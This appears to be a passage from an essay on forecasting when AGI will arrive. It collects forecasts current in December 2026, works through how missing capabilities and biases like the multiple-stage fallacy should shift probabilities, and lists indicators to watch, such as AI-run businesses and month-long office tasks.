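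Faster engineering might also close the continual-learning gap without any new idea. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tests updates to one of its models every five hours and releases those that do better. 张 reports that Millidge, Schulman and O'Neill expect the industry's cycle to shorten from months to weeks, days and eventually hours, and would consider the problem solved when it reaches hours. But forgetting remains an obstacle. O'Neill says that after hundreds of small updates by ordinary fine-tuning, a model starts to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

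Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once automated research speeds up. For data efficiency, there is a good argument for this view. Researchers can measure how many examples a model needs in any subject for which they already have data, by showing it a few and holding back the rest, so they don't need to wait for the nursing managers. If AI researchers used such tests to build a model that learned from as few examples as a person does, scarce data would matter much less everywhere. Lasting memory is harder to improve this way, because each test has to run for as long as the memory is meant to last.

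### Forecasts current in December 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the main method of training models on human feedback, gives one of the shortest timelines. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He thinks even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to compete with.

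Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg provisionally gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, up from the even odds he gave earlier, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His co-founder Hassabis said in October that he expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

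These forecasts are less independent than they look. Patel interviewed Christiano, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Schulman. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research his essay. Several forecasters were also reacting to the same METR report. LEAP's experts are more independent of this group, but they answered in the spring. Where a forecaster gave no number, the table describes the strength of the prediction in words.

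| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Expected | AI automates AI research first |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, much better than people at almost everything | By November 2027 | About 33% | Developers don't slow down |
| Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research | In 2027 | Slightly over 50% | No substantial slowdown |
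| Kokotajlo | AI more capable than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% | No substantial slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Erdil | AI more capable than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | About 20% | None stated |
| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% | None stated |
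| Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65% | Provisional estimate |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Expected | None stated |
| Schulman | AI better than top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | Late 2029 to late 2030 | Possible | None stated |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | In 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | None stated |
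| Mowshowitz | Something close to a Superhuman AI Researcher | By the end of 2028 | Would be surprised otherwise | Nobody acts to slow development |
| LEAP's median expert | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation | By 2039 | About 20% | Most panellists agree that it has arrived |

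## How far a gap should move a forecast

Two people can accept the same trend and the same list of missing abilities and still give very different odds for AGI this decade, because they disagree about how much the list should count. It helps to break the disagreement into smaller questions. Start with the probability that a trend gives, then ask about each gap:

1. Does the milestone require it?
2. If so, how likely are developers to close it by the date?
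3. Does the trend already allow for it?
4. Would the advance that closes it close other gaps too?

AGI requires lasting memory by definition, so a zero for it caps the AGI Score at 90%. For narrower milestones, people have often been wrong about what AI needs. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that in late 2025 coding agents became good enough to trust with whole projects. Yet as far as he could tell, there had been no progress on continual learning or world models, the abilities agents were thought to lack.

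### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. A trend gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. A forecaster thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the milestone requires some missing ability and, if it does, a 0.7 chance that developers add the ability in time. The gap therefore blocks the milestone with probability 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. If the trend ignored the gap entirely, the forecast becomes

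0.60 × (1 − 0.18) ≈ 49%

This gap is more likely than not to matter, and it lowers the forecast by 11 percentage points. If the forecaster were certain that the milestone required the ability, the forecast would be 42%. If she were certain that developers would not add it in time, but still unsure whether the milestone required it, the forecast would be 24%. People who go straight from "AI can't do this" to "AGI is decades away" are treating it as certain both that the milestone requires the ability and that developers will not add it in time.

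Now suppose there are five gaps, each with the same two probabilities. The result depends on how they are connected.

| Connection between the five gaps | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Completely independent | 22% |
| The milestone requires all or none, but each closes separately | 30% |
| The milestone may require any of them, but one advance closes all five | 42% |
| They stand or fall together | 49% |

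The forecaster's estimate can range from 22% to 49% depending on whether she treats the gaps as separate problems, even if her view of each gap stays the same. An AI might forget what a client likes, lose track of a month-long project and repeat a mistake that somebody corrected last week. These could be three problems or one. A useful check is to imagine that a company has fixed one of them and ask how surprising it would be if the other two remained. Most people would be fairly surprised, so it would be a mistake to treat the three as independent. Poor vision is more likely to be a separate problem.

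### What the trend already includes

If the trend already reflects half of the gap's effect, the deduction in the example falls from 18% to 9%, and the forecast is 55%. If the trend already reflects all of the effect, the forecast stays at 60%.

A trend already reflects a gap if some of the measured tasks need the missing ability, because failures on those tasks lower the score. A forecaster may also have raised the threshold to make up for what the tasks leave out, as Lifland did when he required a time horizon of 125 years. Adding more time to his date for messy work would count the messiness twice.

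A complete gap analysis with its own date is a rival forecast, so it should be averaged with the trend rather than used to correct it. Suppose the trend gives 60% and the gap analysis gives 30%. Multiplying them gives 18%, which is lower than either method supports. Averaging them with equal weights gives 45%. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, suggests combining forecasts this way. In its example, the estimated wait is three to four years based on past breakthroughs and 1.5 to two years based on a trend. The combined forecast might be two to three years, with a wider interval because both methods are uncertain.

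### Why parallel work takes as long as the slowest part

Gap lists also go wrong when forecasters add up times that overlap. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, counted one major breakthrough in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3. It argued that AGI needed several more and so should take at least twice that long, which made AGI hard to imagine before the end of 2028 even on a fast path. Adding up the times is reasonable if each breakthrough depends on the last, but if different teams pursue them at the same time, several could arrive in the time it takes to find one.

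Lifland and Jurkovic were right to add up the rows of their table, because each row estimated the extra time needed after the one before. But when teams can work on the gaps separately, as with the translating AI's three weaknesses, the date depends only on the gap that takes longest to close.

When the time each gap will take to close is uncertain, the wait for all of them can be longer than the wait for any one. Suppose each of three gaps has the same chance of closing in any year it is still open, and even odds of closing within three years. If they close independently, the chance that all three close within three years is only one in eight, and the median wait for the last one is about seven years. Tackling them one after another would take much longer, with a median of about eleven and a half years. If a single advance would close all three, the median is three years.

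### Multiplying too many doubtful steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky called this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and identified three mistakes behind it. People forget that each stage's probability should assume the earlier stages succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they avoid very high probabilities, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. For ten stages to give even odds, each needs a probability of about 93%, which people who have been warned about overconfidence may hesitate to assign.

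The first of these mistakes is easy to make in the worked example. The calculation needs the chance that developers close the gap if the trend continues, which is higher than the overall chance because a continuing trend means AI research has gone well. Suppose the chance is 85% if the trend continues and 47.5% if it doesn't, which makes 70% overall. The correct forecast is then 0.60 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.15), or 55%. Using the overall 70% would give 49%.

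Multiplying probabilities is valid if the probabilities are right. Yudkowsky's worst example of the method was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that his figures did assume the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

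The most thorough attempt to apply it to AI is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Their milestone is AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They multiplied ten probabilities:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Inventing the algorithms | 60% |
| Getting AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it for under $25 an hour | 16% |
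| Building cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Producing enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Avoiding five kinds of disruption, from regulation to war | 38% together |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" admits that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and it makes each one conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, it argues that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours but would also be more likely to go to war.

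So their answer depends heavily on one input, though it is not a simple case of the fallacy. AGI that does only cognitive work needs no robots, and many current forecasts assume no disruption. The first three steps alone give 3.8%. The 16% for running costs in the third row comes partly from an estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. Raising that row to 80% would make the result 19%. One reason to raise it is a Redwood Research analysis, reported by Wiblin, in which AI completed METR's benchmark tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. Those are software tasks, and AGI may need much more computation, but the result makes 16% harder to defend.

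### Gaps missing from the list

The opposite error is to assume that once developers close every gap on the list, nothing else will stand in the way. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem, using diagrams of why a car might fail to start. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, asked people how often each cause was to blame. When the researchers left out some of the causes, people should have given much more weight to "all other problems", but they mostly didn't. Even experienced mechanics raised that weight only about half as much as they should have. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, describe the same shortfall and test several explanations for it.

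Forecasters probably make the same mistake with abilities. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for gaps not listed in his table. If he underestimated by the same factor as the mechanics, he should have allowed 11 months. This correction is rough, because nobody has run the experiment with AI forecasters.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause to be more important when the diagram split it into two branches. A list that separates "remembering clients", "remembering procedures" and "remembering mistakes" may make memory look like a larger obstacle than a single entry would, even before anyone multiplies probabilities.

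A forecast based on a list of known gaps needs a larger allowance for unknown ones than a forecast based on a trend. A list written today includes only the obstacles people can see. Researchers have kept meeting unexpected obstacles since GPT-2, and the measured rate of progress already includes the time they spent on them. Someone who starts from a trend should therefore add time for unknown gaps only if there is reason to think they will be worse than before or will affect something the trend doesn't measure.

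In the worked example, suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone requires an ability nobody has listed, and the same 70% chance that developers would add it in time. If the trend doesn't already account for any of this risk, her forecast falls from 49% to 42%.

### Starting from similar cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After a year they had finished a couple of chapters and expected to need about two more years. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how long similar projects had taken. About 40% were never finished, and the others took seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and nobody used the book.

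In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman explains that his team had looked only at its own plan and extrapolated from the first chapters, which were the easiest. He calls this the inside view. The outside view starts with what happened in similar cases and adjusts for anything unusual about the present one. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue that the inside view makes forecasts too optimistic because people anchor on plans and neglect past statistics.

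A forecaster who only lists the abilities AI lacks is taking the inside view. The outside view looks at how long earlier gaps lasted. Most of the well-tested abilities that people said, before 2025, AI lacked took about five years or less to arrive, though AI still makes up facts. Anyone who gives a similar gap only a 20% chance of closing in five years should explain what makes it harder to close.

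These errors mostly ran in the opposite direction from the textbook team's. People who listed AI's gaps tended to expect them to last too long, perhaps because other people closed them with methods the forecasters could not imagine. So taking the outside view doesn't always mean expecting delays. It also works best when the cases are alike, but a gap that nobody can test is not much like the ones that closed quickly, and AGI itself has no earlier cases to compare with.

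Experts' intuition isn't a very good guide to how far a gap should move a forecast. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. About a third of experts predicted it would arrive 16 to 25 years after the time they were writing, as did 39% of non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

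Gap analysis can improve on this if forecasters give each gap a date. Armstrong and Sotala point to research showing that experts do better when they can break a problem into parts and find out quickly whether they were right. A forecaster who expects models to read analogue clocks by next summer will soon find out whether she was right and can adjust her other dates, instead of waiting fourteen years to test a single forecast of AGI in 2040.

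They also distinguished "grind", which takes money and steady effort, from insight, which is much harder to schedule. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close, but added that the problem could at least be stated clearly, whereas nobody knew what insights AI might require. Fourteen years later Alpöge used Claude to find a proof, which Lean's community certified. The time people have spent stuck on a problem is weaker evidence that a solution is far off once AI can help search for one, at least when a computer can check the answer.

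### When a gap deserves more weight

A gap should move a forecast more when scores on a good test of it have stayed flat while models improved at other things. Judging by GPT-4 and GPT-5, which both scored zero, memory storage is such a gap. Models have been getting better at running a business, so that gap should move a forecast less. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation described by Wiblin, models start with $500 and manage a vending machine. The best result was about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. Its creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. Another year of tenfold growth would exceed that, but two results are weak evidence of a trend, and the winning strategy involves getting stock for almost nothing.

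The gap should also move the forecast more if the trend doesn't measure it. For example, the time horizon on programming tasks doesn't measure whether a model will remember a client.

Gaps that block AI research are a special case because they can delay AGI even when AGI does not require the ability. Suppose the 60% trend assumes that AI will speed up research, and that the chance would be only 35% without the speed-up. If research needs some ability that has a 0.7 chance of arriving in time, the forecast is

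0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 35% = 52.5%

Lacking the ability lowers the forecast by 7.5 points, even though the milestone doesn't directly require it. Research taste may be required both for AGI and for faster research. If so, it deserves even more weight.

A gap deserves less weight when scores are rising steadily, when an easy workaround exists, or when companies know how to close it but have not made the effort. It also deserves less if automated researchers could test many solutions quickly. A weak sense of rhythm is probably one such gap. Continual learning is harder to classify, because it has decent workarounds for some jobs but no quick test.

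### What to watch

The most useful new evidence would come from messy work, where success is hard to check and trends are least informative. By July 2026 AI was extremely good at short professional tasks. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, graders preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the graders were themselves AI models. But Wiblin reports that the same model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time on AA-Briefcase, which sets about a month of office work with thousands of untidy files.

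He also describes two real businesses that the company Andon Labs put under AI management. The AI running a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish permits, but it ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. A shop in San Francisco lost $30,000 in about three months, mostly on rent. Many cafés run by people fail too, so one loss proves little, but a steady profit would be informative.

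| What to watch | Raises the odds of AGI by 2030 | Lowers them |
|---|---|---|
| Learning over weeks or months | Agents with experience produce better final work than fresh copies | Experience still only gets them started sooner |
| AI-run businesses | They make steady profits without human rescue | They keep losing money as models improve |
| Month-long office projects | AI completes most of them in full | Scores stay near 3% while coding improves |
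| AI research | AI improves the most important parts of training without help | AI writes all the code but progress hardly speeds up |
| Whole jobs | Employers hand over a job and find nothing else missing | Each closed gap reveals another that prevents the handover |
| New methods | At least one advance as large as reasoning models each year | Several years without one |
| Computing power | Companies keep expanding it quickly through 2030 | Growth slows before AI can do most research |

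The row on new methods is based on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which expected that reaching AGI within three or four years would require about one such breakthrough a year. Its other signs of fast progress toward AGI included superhuman scores on hard mathematics, which AI has since achieved, and AI that could find a company's brand guidelines and past results for itself and use them to draft the next marketing campaign. The computing row matters because, as Wiblin points out, AI companies are on course to use a huge share of the world's chips and memory by 2030, after which they can't keep growing by taking supplies from other industries.

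There is still no good measure of whether AI is improving faster at tidy or messy work. Kwa's research note for METR suggests ways to track automation directly, such as counting how many kinds of task AI takes over each year, or giving older models the jobs people now give to newer ones. Repeating either exercise for messy work would help show whether a gap is closing.

A single observation should usually move a forecast only modestly. All the evidence from the first half of 2026 brought Wiblin's expected date for AGI forward by about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project brought their medians for TED-AI forward by about a year and a half in the first quarter.

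Suppose the gap is the ability to run a small business, and a forecaster thinks developers have a 70% chance of closing it by 2030. Suppose also that an AI-run shop has a 60% chance of making a profit by the end of 2027 if developers are going to close the gap by 2030, and a 15% chance if they are not. A profit would raise the chance of closing the gap to 90%, and the forecast for AGI by 2030 from 49% to 57%. No profit would lower the chance of closing the gap to 52%, and the forecast to 43%. The forecaster should write down these probabilities before the shop publishes its accounts, because afterwards it is easy to decide that making a profit was never a hard test.
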